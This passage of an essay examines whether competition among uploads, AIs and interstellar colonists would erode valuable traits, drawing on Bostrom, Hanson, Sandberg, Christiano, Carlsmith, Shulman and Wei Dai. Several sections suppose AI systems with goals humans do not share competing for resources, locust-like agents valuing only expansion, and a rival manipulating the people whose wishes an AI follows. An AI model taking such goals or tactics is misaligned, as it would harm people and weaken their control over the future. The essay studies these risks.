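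The argument also assumes that the efficient arrangement of modules would not be conscious. One of Caplan's readers argued that anyone who knew enough to emulate a brain would also know how to remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied in the comments that no known part of the brain produces self-awareness and could be cut out without damaging the rest. The reader answered that emulating a brain would also require enormous advances in brain science, but neither of them could point to much evidence.

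### Work without play

In Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, workers remain conscious, but most of what makes life worth living becomes rare or disappears. The possible losses he lists include humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. Humans do these things because a taste for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, the fittest life might be unbroken, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

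This assumes that play, art and friendship would lower productivity more than they raised it. That is probably partly false while uploads still have essentially human brains. People who never rest do worse work, so a lender who wanted to be repaid would allow uploads some time off. Hanson's uploads do have leisure.

But copying makes it possible to cut back on rest without redesigning anyone. Hanson predicts that most work would be done by "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day and ended or retired by its close, with many of their tasks taking about an hour of experienced time. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever the copy would have learned is lost. A spur made from a well-rested upload would remember that upload's holiday and would not need one of its own. Thousands of spurs could therefore share the memory of one holiday, and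 each would experience only work after being copied. The activities on Bostrom's list would survive, but they would make up a much smaller share of all experience than the uploads' memories suggest.

Such activities would disappear completely only if engineers produced minds that worked just as well without them. That would be hard to do by editing a human brain. It seems much easier with artificial minds designed from scratch, which might not need rest as humans do.

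### Costly display

Our ancestors danced and told jokes when life was much harder, so modern wealth cannot fully explain why people do more than what is useful. Biologists explain many such habits as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so peahens take the tail as a sign of good genes. Similarly, a witty speech shows intelligence and a lavish party shows wealth. Play, and perhaps even consciousness, might then survive fierce competition because they signal other qualities.

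Bostrom finds it hard to rule out that some human traits would survive as extravagant displays, but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many such displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. Second, minds might have more efficient ways to prove their worth. Banks already prefer account statements to designer suits and Rolex watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Third, an extravagant display can have no value in itself. For example, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held potlatches at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of accumulated wealth.

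The point about mates seems the weakest of the three, since uploads would still have employers, allies and rivals to show off to. Hanson thinks uploads would also want sex and romance, though they would not need them to reproduce. The point about auditing is much stronger, and Hanson describes a way it could work. Two uploads each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy shows the other its secret evidence. The computer outputs only a single yes or no. One upload can then prove "you would agree with me if you knew what I know" without revealing anything more.

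Hanson also predicts that uploads would show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would know each other better, but he does not expect them to stop. Groups of copies might pay a young member to do something impressive so that all the older ones could boast about it. Some display therefore seems likely to survive, though it is hard to say whether it would be more like music or more like a potlatch.

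### Whether harsh competition would produce human values again

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged the idea that competition destroys values, arguing that it produced human values. On his account, affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness arose because our ancestors lived for most of their history close to the limit of what their environment could support.

Millidge begins with plankton, which exist in a great many kinds even though they compete fiercely for the same sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Their diversity shows that competition does not always produce a single winner. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it cannot be good at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it. And once a species becomes common, its rivals gain more by evolving ways to counter it, which erodes its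 advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to people banding together against a would-be tyrant.

Plankton show that competition can lead to variety, but Millidge grants that they presumably have no values. For humans, he argues that a group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours whatever holds groups together. Love and friendship help people support one another in bad times. Anger leads people to punish cheats, envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful, and curiosity leads people to discover better ways of doing things. Cultures then turn these drives into teachable ideas such as honour, duty and justice. Many other animals show affection or play, so the drives are not unique to humans, and Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

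He says that such values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AIs might not meet all of them:

- Power is spread fairly evenly, so that a coalition can restrain any one agent. An AI far ahead of the others would have less reason to cooperate, though being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together.
- Agents gain from dealing with each other. Two AIs that each cared about only one thing would have fewer opportunities to trade than two humans, who want many things at different times.
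- Cheating is possible, so there is some use for norms against it. If AIs could read each other's thoughts, they might cooperate extremely well without needing anything like honesty.
- Agents communicate, deal with each other repeatedly and remember what happened. AIs would probably be better at this than humans.
- Agents cannot work out every consequence. "Do not steal" is a useful rule for people who cannot calculate exactly when theft would pay, but AIs with enough computing power might do without such rules.

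Millidge also notes that AIs might merge rather than trade, which would require changing much of the game theory behind his argument.

Even if all the conditions held, cooperation is not the same as friendship. A supplier who delivers on time for 30 years because the contract is profitable is cooperating, whereas a friend still visits when the other person has nothing left to offer. Humans evolved affection, perhaps because our ancestors could not calculate well enough to get the benefits of friendship any other way, and it keeps influencing them when it stops being useful. An agent that understands those benefits can decide to be helpful only for as long as that is useful. This does not require superhuman intelligence, since ordinary people quickly drop useful habits once circumstances change, and a strategic agent could treat its alliances the same way. Similarly, an agent can explore because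 it expects to learn something, without being curious or playful.

It also matters who is included in cooperation. Corporations keep agreements, guard their reputations and punish partners who cheat, but most people would see no value in a world that contained only corporations. Human norms of fairness developed mainly among people who could help or hurt each other. Other animals mostly lack that power over people, and they have benefited far less from human cooperation.

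Millidge's argument gives good reasons to expect trust, reputation and some form of law among competing AIs, so competition seems less likely to leave a uniform world of solitary predators. It gives weaker reasons to expect the feelings that accompany these in humans, because better technology could remove many of the conditions that made those feelings useful.

### What a fully competitive world might contain

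The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes through these possibilities trait by trait in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He considers a world under constant selection for agents that value power, growth and resource consumption for their own sake. The most extreme of these agents have locust-like values. They want to consume resources and expand as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they gain. Carlsmith regretted the label in the discussion afterwards because it makes such agents sound like pests. He does not imagine them as mindless, since they would have to build spaceships and outwit intelligent rivals.

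His general worry is that strong selection for one of two things tends to produce it without the other, even if they used to occur together. On this view, a trait's survival depends on how closely it is tied to success in competition.

| Trait | Why it might survive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and knowledge | Rivals keep creating new problems to solve | Likely to keep growing |
| Consciousness | It may come with any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself | An open question |
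| Pleasure | It may come with getting what one wants | Harder to count on than consciousness |
| Beauty | Efficient things, such as gazelles, can be beautiful | Doubtful, since missiles are not very beautiful and factories are only okay |
| Love and friendship | Cooperation pays | Perhaps a little, but not towards the weak |
| Diversity | Competitors keep adapting and changing strategy | Possible, and a potential point in this world's favour |

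Whether consciousness would survive matters most, because without it there could be no pleasure and probably no love. If every agent that models itself and the world is conscious to some degree, even Bostrom's outsourcers might be conscious. A rented arithmetic module would presumably feel nothing, but an executive module that represented its own goals, or a large colony of modules, might feel something. Consciousness would not make their experiences good, however, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a fully competitive world would contain a great deal of suffering.

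An audience member questioned the verdict on intelligence, suggesting that the most efficient locust might be something like a blight, which spreads without thinking. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen but thought that agents facing clever opponents would probably have to be clever too. He added that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. This somewhat supports the hope for diversity, because no single design has to win everywhere.

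Another questioner asked whether such a world might contain good things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith was not very hopeful, because specific things do not usually arise by accident. He thought one would need a reason to believe these unknown goods were connected to power.

These are all intuitions that one philosopher offers tentatively. He thinks a fully competitive world could still have some value, and suggests that people might see it roughly as they now see wild nature, which some find appalling and others consider a mixture of good and bad. But he also finds it plausible that such a world would be "really, really bad," and thinks that is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

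## Races for resources that nobody owns

On Earth, property rules would often limit competition as fierce as Carlsmith imagines, but they would not in the setting of Hanson's 1998 model of interstellar colonisation. A permissive framework forbids people to take a star from its owner but does not cover unowned stars, and in the model, whoever lands first at an unowned star gets it.

### One survivor from each oasis

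Hanson pictures space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars, which hold most of the useful resources. A seed is anything that can cross the desert and start a colony at an oasis. The colony grows until it can launch seeds of its own. Many seeds never arrive, because they break down or hit dust on the way.

The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next oases is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) · A(b(v,h)x))

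- x is the distance each seed travels, and v is its speed.
- T is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v of it, so the colony spends T − x/v growing.
- R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by then, after paying for a launch site.
- h is the seed's hardness, meaning its ability to survive the trip.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed with that speed and hardness.
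- A is mortality, the number of seeds the colony has to launch for one to survive on average. It rises with distance, and b sets how quickly.

For example, a colony with a million units of resources could launch 100,000 seeds that use 10 units each. If one seed in 1,000 survives the flight, A is 1,000 and G is 100.

A line of colonists can stay at the front only if G is at least 1, since otherwise it dies out. Hanson therefore looks for the values of x, T, v and h that solve this problem:

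maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

The ratio x/T is the line's average speed, counting both flights and stops. The colony in the example has far more surviving offspring than it needs to replace itself. Some of its descendants could launch sooner, with fewer resources, or aim farther and lose more seeds, and still replace themselves. They would reach new oases before their relatives did. Their own descendants could do the same, until no surplus remained to trade for speed and G had fallen to 1. At that point, on average, only one seed from each oasis at the front founds a new colony, whether the oasis launched ten or ten trillion.

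A very small delay is enough to lose this race. Suppose one group of colonists advances 10 light-years every 100 years, while a second does the same but delays each launch by a year to hold a festival. After a million years, the first group has travelled 100,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way, and the second is 990 light-years behind. The second group may be comfortable, but it no longer settles new stars.

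Hanson's solution also shows what the winners spend their resources on. In simplified notation, the speed of the front, w, satisfies

1/w = 1/v + m/g

where m is the rate at which seeds are failing per light-year at the end of the flight, and g is the colony's growth rate when it launches. The first term on the right is the flying time per light-year, and the second is the growing time. If seeds fly at half the speed of light and fail at 10% per light-year, and colonies are growing 5% a year at launch, each light-year takes two years of flight and two of growth. The front then moves at a quarter of the speed of light. To go faster, colonists need faster seeds, tougher seeds or quicker growth. Toughness can be worth an extraordinary amount. If the risk per light-year is constant and a trillion seeds have to leave for one to arrive, a million seeds that are twice as hard would do just as well,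 so each could cost up to a million times as much. Whatever a colony spends on art or comfort is no longer available for any of this.

The result requires colonists with varied values, the freedom to act on them, and no enforcement of claims to empty oases. Hanson finds the lack of enforcement especially natural at the front, where seeds may travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and police would struggle to catch them. Colonies must also pass on their values fairly reliably, over enough generations for selection to work. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving.

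### What the front leaves behind

Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model predicts that the colonists would leave a great deal unused, although the paper's title suggests enormous waste. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might take too long for colonists in a hurry. Hanson does not estimate what fraction of all resources they would burn. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much apparently unused matter and starlight.

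Other colonists could use what the first wave left. Hanson concedes that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow the first, and he calls the lack of attention to them perhaps the paper's most serious gap. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume. The model is therefore much better evidence about who would live at the front than about who would own most of the settled universe.

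Hanson went further in this direction ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. A colony could leave a few settlers behind while slowing down only slightly. The settlers could then develop the abandoned oasis and its neighbours, making the region "lively and full" instead of dead. Competition at the front would select only weakly against leaving settlers, and it would not determine what they were like. He thinks their way of life could be fairly arbitrary for a long time.

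This considerably weakens the case for value erosion, because most of the settled volume would lie far behind the front. Some of the problem remains, because all the settlers would descend from people who had raced for many generations, and they might no longer be able to want much else. Hanson also expects local selection to favour some kinds of settler eventually.

### Coordination in the crucial era

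In a 2008 essay, Hanson argues that the crucial era for coordination begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. As long as the region around Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, people there can restrain colonists who refuse to cooperate, because later, richer and better-equipped expeditions can overrun them. Once growth and innovation slow, reprisals become much harder because everyone has similar technology, nothing travels faster than light, and the colonists at the front are already far away. They can also dodge long-distance weapons by moving unpredictably.

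Hanson illustrates the alternative with a strong central government that keeps all colonists to nearly the same standard personality for a million years. If that personality preferred slow colonisation, colonisation would be slow. This is an extreme example, and Hanson does not work out how much less coordination would still keep colonisation slow. But he suggests that even one or two colonists determined to win at any cost could be enough to make his analysis of the front apply, given enough generations of competition.

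Hanson has modest confidence in the whole scenario, giving at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He does not recommend or condemn that future, and thinks the colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

### Few generations, little time for selection

The model needs many generations, but travel between stars may not involve that many. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years would take about 10,000 generations, while a seed that flew straight to its destination would need only one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to every other galaxy they could reach, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun puts out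 in minutes or hours. If so, whoever launched first could settle nearly everything directly, and theirs would be the values that spread.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes this difference from Hanson's model, in which colonists settle nearby oases one after another and evolutionary pressure has plenty of time to act. Some stops would still be worthwhile on the longest journeys, but so few that selection would act over very few generations. In an expanding universe, a probe launched at half the speed of light could eventually reach places about 4 billion light-years away. If it refuelled and sped up again every billion years, it could reach about 7.5 billion light-years, but stopping more often would add almost nothing.

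Hanson had ruled this out in the 2008 essay by assuming that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. Whether he is right depends largely on dust, which hits a fast probe like a bomb. Sandberg finds that the danger increases fairly abruptly at a certain distance. Up to that distance, a few spare probes make up for losses, but beyond it the number required rises exponentially. He cannot say exactly what that distance is, because it depends on the probes' design and on how much heavy dust there is between the stars.

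Even with few generations, the first race would be intense, since a rival who arrives a year earlier still takes the whole star. But having few generations would change which qualities win. When two groups start from the same place and can see what the other is doing, Sandberg expects the one with more resources to win, because it can send the same probes to the same targets at higher speed. A group may also arrive sooner by waiting for better engines, since over a billion light-years, an increase in speed of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

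In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive in about 240 years. A weaker group would need about 360 years if it left directly, but it could arrive in 214 years if it first settled nearby systems and used their resources for a faster launch. It would lose if it spent less than 7 years or more than 40 gathering resources. Colonists who left each system as soon as possible would do badly in such a race, though those who stopped for centuries of leisure would probably do worse.

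### What speed costs

Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest, with perfect efficiency, to power them. Sandberg shows that the highest speed they can reach is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table applies this formula to a trip of 100,000 light-years, ignoring dust and the fuel needed for braking. The last column shows how long after a beam of light the probes would arrive.

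| Share of resources used as fuel | Share left for probes | Speed | Years behind light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.44c | 129,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.87c | 15,500 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.995c | 504 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99995c | 5 |

This table supports opposite conclusions. Moving from the third row to the fourth means giving up nine-tenths of the probes for only half a percent more speed, so a sensible coloniser would stop well before burning everything. But a group in the fourth row beats one in the third by 499 years, and if the star goes to whoever arrives first, that is as good as winning by 100,000. On this view, racers would burn so much precisely because each small gain in speed takes so many resources.

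A simple contest shows how bad this could get. Two owners each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn any part of its holdings, and gets a share of the new galaxy in proportion to what it burns. If the first burns a and the second burns b, the first ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

galaxies. In equilibrium each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of everything it has. They then split the new galaxy equally, just as they could have done without burning anything. If ten equal owners compete instead of two, each burns 90% of its holdings. Nobody in this contest has locust-like values, and selection plays no part, so the waste comes entirely from the rule that rewards racing.

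The contest depends on burning more fuel always winning a larger share, which is disputed. Dust and radiation probably limit how fast probes can travel, and once every racer reaches that limit, more fuel is useless. Sandberg also calculates that the fuel would come from a fairly small region. Even if each probe needed 100 million times as much energy, colonists would have to gather resources from a region only about 464 times as wide, because volume grows with the cube of distance. He concludes that racing for speed alone would use up very little of what colonists could reach.

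Racers at the speed limit could still send more probes to improve their chances of claiming the same star. Sandberg says that this could in principle consume any amount of resources. Racers might also use a lot of resources fighting over new arrivals. But it is unclear how quickly anyone could extract most of a star's energy, and if it took millions of years, much of the energy would probably be left when the race ended. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* leaves the size of the likely waste open for this reason, which seems right. The physics makes it less likely that colonists would burn most of the universe for speed, but it does not rule out other wasteful ways of competing.

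### If settled systems are easy to defend

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably invade a settled system, because its owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. The invader would then have spent resources on the trip and gained nothing. In his 2008 essay, Hanson likewise assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it.

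Easy defence would protect values other than growth once settlement was over, because the owners of a system would not have to grow to stay safe. A civilisation of music lovers could go on giving concerts for billions of years beside a neighbour that did nothing but expand. Selection might continue among the inhabitants of each system, but competition between systems would largely stop. If conquest were easy, owners who neglected their military strength would lose their systems, even if they had acquired them peacefully.

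But easy defence also makes it more valuable to arrive first. Forethought's 2025 essay considers a rule of "finders keepers" for star systems and concludes that whichever groups had the most power when settlement began could keep that power indefinitely. Later owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. In the nightwatchman essay, Forethought warns that such a free-for-all could reward racing, and in the worst case favour the spread of locust-like values, even if every settled system were perfectly secure.

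Nobody could easily correct the outcome later. News of a violation might take millions of years to reach a neighbouring galaxy, and the neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences instead of sending help. Sandberg therefore thinks that, although speed takes few resources, missing or bad ground rules could cause major waste if colonists lose contact before anyone has settled the rules. He cites earlier work he co-wrote, which argues that resources are worth most in the far future and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. That number depends on speculative claims about what future civilisations will want and be able to do, but early conflict could waste a great deal even if the number is far too high.

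### Unowned resources closer to home

A society can forbid force, theft and fraud and still need a rule for how people acquire things that nobody owns yet, because rules about existing property do not decide who gets them. This problem arises whenever people gain access to a new resource, on Earth or beyond it. Hanson suggests that his analysis may also apply to companies colonising "spaces of possible concepts and designs".

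In practice, a "first come, first served" rule favours agents who are fast, already rich or willing to neglect everything else, even though it looks neutral because it specifies no winner. Allotting claims in advance could remove the reason to race, but someone would have to decide who gets what share.

Governments already use first-come rules in space. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, grants radio spectrum rights in geostationary orbit on this basis, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Operators in low Earth orbit need a state sponsor and must go through a filing process designed to prevent interference. Filing lets operators compete without burning fuel. The Moon has no comparable system. The Belfer Center's *new space race* describes the lunar south pole, which probably contains water ice, as a focus of rivalry between the United States and China, where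 arriving first can bring influence over later access.

The law is unclear about who may own resources found in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation, but people disagree about whether it also bans private appropriation, and whether a company may own material it has removed from the ground. *Star Wars*, published by the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, says that until recently the treaty was usually read as banning both. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) welcomes a 2015 US law that laid the basis for private property rights in space, arguing that companies would otherwise have little reason to take risks. Secure ownership gives people a reason to develop a resource, but if they get ownership by arriving first, it also gives them a reason to race for it.

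A single race does not necessarily change what people value. Hanson's model requires the winners of each round to have an advantage in the next. In the 2008 essay, Hanson acknowledges that people far behind a frontier have recently competed well with people on it, because large settled economies have advantages of scale. He assumes that widely separated stars would lack such advantages. Ordinary gold rushes may therefore waste a lot of effort without changing the wider society's values much.

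The Sun's energy might be different, because a head start could compound. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a swarm of solar collectors, built from asteroid material, that power the production of more collectors. In the construction plan it cites, miners collect 99% of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project. A rival who started four years after this growth took off would need about 80 times the first builder's initial investment to catch up. According to the essay, current law would allow someone to take control of the Sun's energy this way.

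The essay proposes that a builder might disguise the early stages as asteroid mining. One reader replied that any power with the necessary technology would already be racing to grow its economy and would hardly wait a year to begin. Another compared today's space technology to a medieval blacksmith's shop and the proposed swarm to a gigafactory, and pointed out that the research to close the gap would be hard to hide. These objections make a secret victory less likely, but they do not remove the incentive to race. Builders competing openly could harm each other without touching anyone's equipment. Collectors closer to the Sun would shade those behind them, so each builder would have a reason to move inward until the heat became too difficult to manage or the collectors melted. Under a ban on theft, it would still be unclear whether the owner of a solar panel also owns the sunlight that was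 about to reach it.

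## Whether good values are a competitive handicap

The main objection to the erosion argument is that patient agents with almost any long-run aim would gather resources first and use them later. Someone who wants to put on concerts for the next billion years has as much reason to rush to collect sunlight as someone who wants only more solar collectors, because energy claimed early can power concerts later. Agents with different values would therefore behave alike while the competition lasted, and selection would not favour one set of values over another.

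Similarly, in Blume and Easley's market models, a patient music lover keeps a share of the wealth. But the objection also covers agents who have to race, bargain and fight, which those models leave out.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave the objection its best-known form. Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems with aims that humans do not share control 1% of all resources, and humans control the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from a proof about board games, in which the first player could copy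 any winning strategy that the second player might have.

If the assumption holds, humans should do well, according to a symmetry argument that Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor. If AI systems hold 1% of resources and humans hold the other 99%, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems and able to do whatever the AI systems do. None of the 100 competitors has an advantage, so each can expect about 1% of the influence over the future, and humans can expect about 99% in total.

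Christiano defends the assumption by arguing that most ways of gaining resources work equally well whatever the resources are for. An AI that serves humans can make the same investments as one that does not, and use the proceeds for different ends. Some strategies are harder to copy. For example, people may prefer to work with others who share their values, which helps a large group more than a small one. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. The assumption therefore works best for values that are already common.

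Carlsmith expects machines eventually to outdo biological humans at almost every job, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard does the work, but its purpose comes from the parents' concern for the children. AI systems could similarly earn money and fight wars for people who would be hopeless at either. Alignment research tries to reduce the burden of making a powerful system pursue what its owner wants. Carlsmith asks what happens if there is no such burden but the owner's values are themselves a disadvantage.

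### Four days behind after ten billion light-years

In 2012 Carl Shulman tried to estimate how large such a disadvantage would be in a race across space like the one Hanson describes. In his scenario, two civilisations start expanding at about the same time, near each other, in an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The other has locust-like values and wants only to expand as fast as it can. Shulman argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could expand at close to full speed until it reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then turn to producing welfare.

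His estimate has four steps:

1. A self-replicating probe has to carry an AI, detailed star maps and a vast library of technology, which might come to many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).
2. Instructions to produce welfare once the race is over, or just to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to this data.
3. The probe also needs engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment. If these outweigh the data storage a thousandfold, the extra instructions slow the probe by about one part in a trillion.
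4. While the locusts travel 10 billion light-years, their rivals travel 9,999,999,999.99.

At close to the speed of light, the difference is about four days. Dust and uneven distances between stars would matter far more. The festival-goers in the earlier example lost 1% of their speed, whereas carrying a set of instructions for later would slow travelers very little.

If space were unlimited, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and could surround their rivals. But in an expanding universe colonists can travel only billions of light-years, so the race would end long before the handicap mattered.

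Shulman accepts that the welfare-minded colonists would also burn resources for speed at first, whenever doing so gained them more than it used up. They could cut back as the accessible universe filled up, and they would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they settled. This could save a great deal, because half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer 21% of its radius. One reader objected that switching at the right moment would take a lot of foresight and self-control. That is true of people, but building patience into a probe is a different problem.

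The exact figures are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The estimate seems convincing about the burden of carrying good values along. It is much less informative about what happens if the two civilisations fight, or if one is willing to use up far more resources than the other.

### Losses that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith begins his reply by separating two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, the usual example, each side builds weapons because the other does, although both would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. In the second, competition favours one side because of what it values, even if no resources are wasted.

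In principle, the parties to a wasteful race could agree to stop. Carlsmith is optimistic about this because nobody wants the waste, and better technology should make agreements easier. Assadi describes two obstacles that even rational parties face. Each side may not know how strong the other is, and each may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its word. The United States, for instance, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing something that makes them easier to destroy. Cryptographic methods might one day let a government prove such a claim without revealing anything else.

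Even a successful agreement might not preserve the original balance between values, because its terms would depend on what each side can threaten to do. But it would at least prevent everyone from wasting most of their resources.

### Why bargaining fails with locusts

Suppose colonists could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next region slightly sooner and claim half a galaxy that a rival would otherwise have taken. Colonists who want to fill galaxies with happy people would refuse, because they would lose twice what they gained. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, would also refuse, because it needs matter for paperclips. Locusts would accept, and in Carlsmith's version they burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

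Carlsmith's locusts have a real competitive advantage, which their rivals can't copy without destroying what they are competing for. The rivals can't bargain it away either. If two paperclip maximisers were burning galaxies to beat each other, both could agree to stop and have more left for paperclips, but a locust has no use for the galaxies that an agreement would save. The locusts also enjoy building weapons, so they would turn down any offer to disarm.

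The argument depends heavily on what the locusts want. An agent that only wanted to control as much territory as possible might accept a treaty that guaranteed it the territory it expected to win, since it would then avoid the risk of losing. Bargaining fails completely only with agents that value the burning or the fighting for its own sake, a narrower group than all agents that want growth.

Carlsmith concedes that picking such a convenient opponent is "a little cheat-sy". Strategy stealing can fail relative to some possible set of values without failing relative to any that someone actually holds, and he considers this a reason for hope. However, he also thinks values could gradually drift toward those of the locusts. Agents that come to value power a little for its own sake may do slightly better than those that don't, and their successors may value it more.

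It is unclear how strong this pull would be. A strategic agent could expand without valuing expansion itself, just as it can cooperate without feeling friendship. Patient agents already pursue power when it is worth the sacrifice, so valuing power for its own sake helps only when they would consider the sacrifice too great. If such cases are rare, partial locusts would gain very little.

### If defence is easier than attack

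One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought that even full-blown locusts would do limited damage. The reader gave about an 80% chance that whoever first reaches resources in space can defend them with little effort. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

The calculation assumes that locusts take nearly everything if attack is easier than defence, and hardly anything that matters if defence is easier. The 80% is one person's estimate, although Hanson and Sandberg also assume that settled systems are easy to defend. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident about this, which seems to surprise him. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge incoming weapons. Owners who wanted to be safe would then have to build less efficient ones, so defence would take more resources than it appears to.

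The 20% also covers only the danger from locusts, and the same reader mentioned two others that might be comparable. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. An agent with few resources could ruin everything if it could set this off, and the reader put the chance that this is possible at about 40%. The other is a hasty race to launch probes, which would put people who want to think first at a disadvantage.

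A fifth of the reachable universe would be a huge loss in absolute terms. But it would be much smaller than the loss the erosion argument predicts, in which competition eventually leaves almost nothing of value.

### Scruples and threats

Strategy stealing can fail in ways that don't involve locusts. Carlsmith lists several others, and Christiano lists eleven. Christiano considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important of his eleven, and several of the rest depend on what decent people refuse to do.

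The simplest case is a rival who is willing to lie, cheat and steal. A permissive framework forbids these things, so good enforcement would remove much of the advantage. It would not help people whose scruples rule out things the law allows. For example, an upload might refuse to make copies that would live poorly, while a competitor could legally make them. Christiano thinks that strong preferences about how one acquires resources probably do violate the assumption, unless a majority can agree to stop anyone who lacks those preferences.

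The winning strategy may also cause the harm that one side wants to prevent. If the cheapest way to run an economy involved great suffering, people who cared about suffering could match their rivals only by causing it. Carlsmith warns against treating the success of liberal societies as proof that this will not happen. A hundred years of success is weak evidence about all possible political systems, and some unpleasant ones could be more competitive.

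Threats create a different problem. Christiano imagines that 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. If the small group can credibly threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, the large group cannot copy the threat, because it has too much to lose.

Wei Dai (2026), in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, uses a small game to show how good values can be a handicap even for people who judge actions only by their results. A cautious player values winning at 3, a rival's victory at 2, and a catastrophe that ruins both at 0. A reckless player values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first, and each player can surrender, wait or gamble. A gamble has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

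If the cautious player waits, the reckless player will gamble, since that is worth 1.8 on average, compared with 1.5 for waiting. The cautious player therefore faces these choices:

| Cautious player's choice | What happens | Average value to the cautious player |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% chance of winning, 40% chance of ruin | 1.8 |
| Wait | The reckless player gambles | 1.2 |
| Surrender | The reckless player wins | 2.0 |

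The cautious player's best choice is to surrender, so the reckless player wins outright without taking any risk, just by caring less about ruin. The cautious player would have preferred that both wait, which is worth 2.5, but can offer nothing to persuade the other to agree. The players do not fail to coordinate, and they waste nothing.

Christiano's symmetry argument does not apply to this game because it assumes a fixed total, where whatever one side loses, others gain. One reader replied that if people had fully solved alignment, the long-run future would be close to a fixed total, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai answered that large wars are also possible, and that this possibility gives an advantage to those willing to threaten them. Christiano had expected recklessness not to matter much, reasoning that destroying the world on purpose is easier than doing it by accident.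 That may be right about accidents, but it doesn't rule out the advantage Dai described from threatening war.

### Fragile people and catchy ideas

Good values may also be a handicap because an AI that served humans would presumably want to keep them alive. Christiano points out that a rival could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. But machines are vulnerable too because they rely on complex infrastructure, so the advantage could go either way. In an extreme case, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this would work, though most people would hate it, and that it will almost certainly not be necessary.

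A rival can also exploit people's importance without killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few would accept such isolation.

Ordinary persuasion can favour some values too. Christiano suggests that it might be easier to win converts to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of human values. People with catchy ideas would then have a strategy that others could not copy. He considers this more important than human fragility because it could matter before powerful AI exists. The problem is especially awkward for a permissive framework, which protects honest persuasion, however one-sided the results, because it involves no force, theft or fraud.

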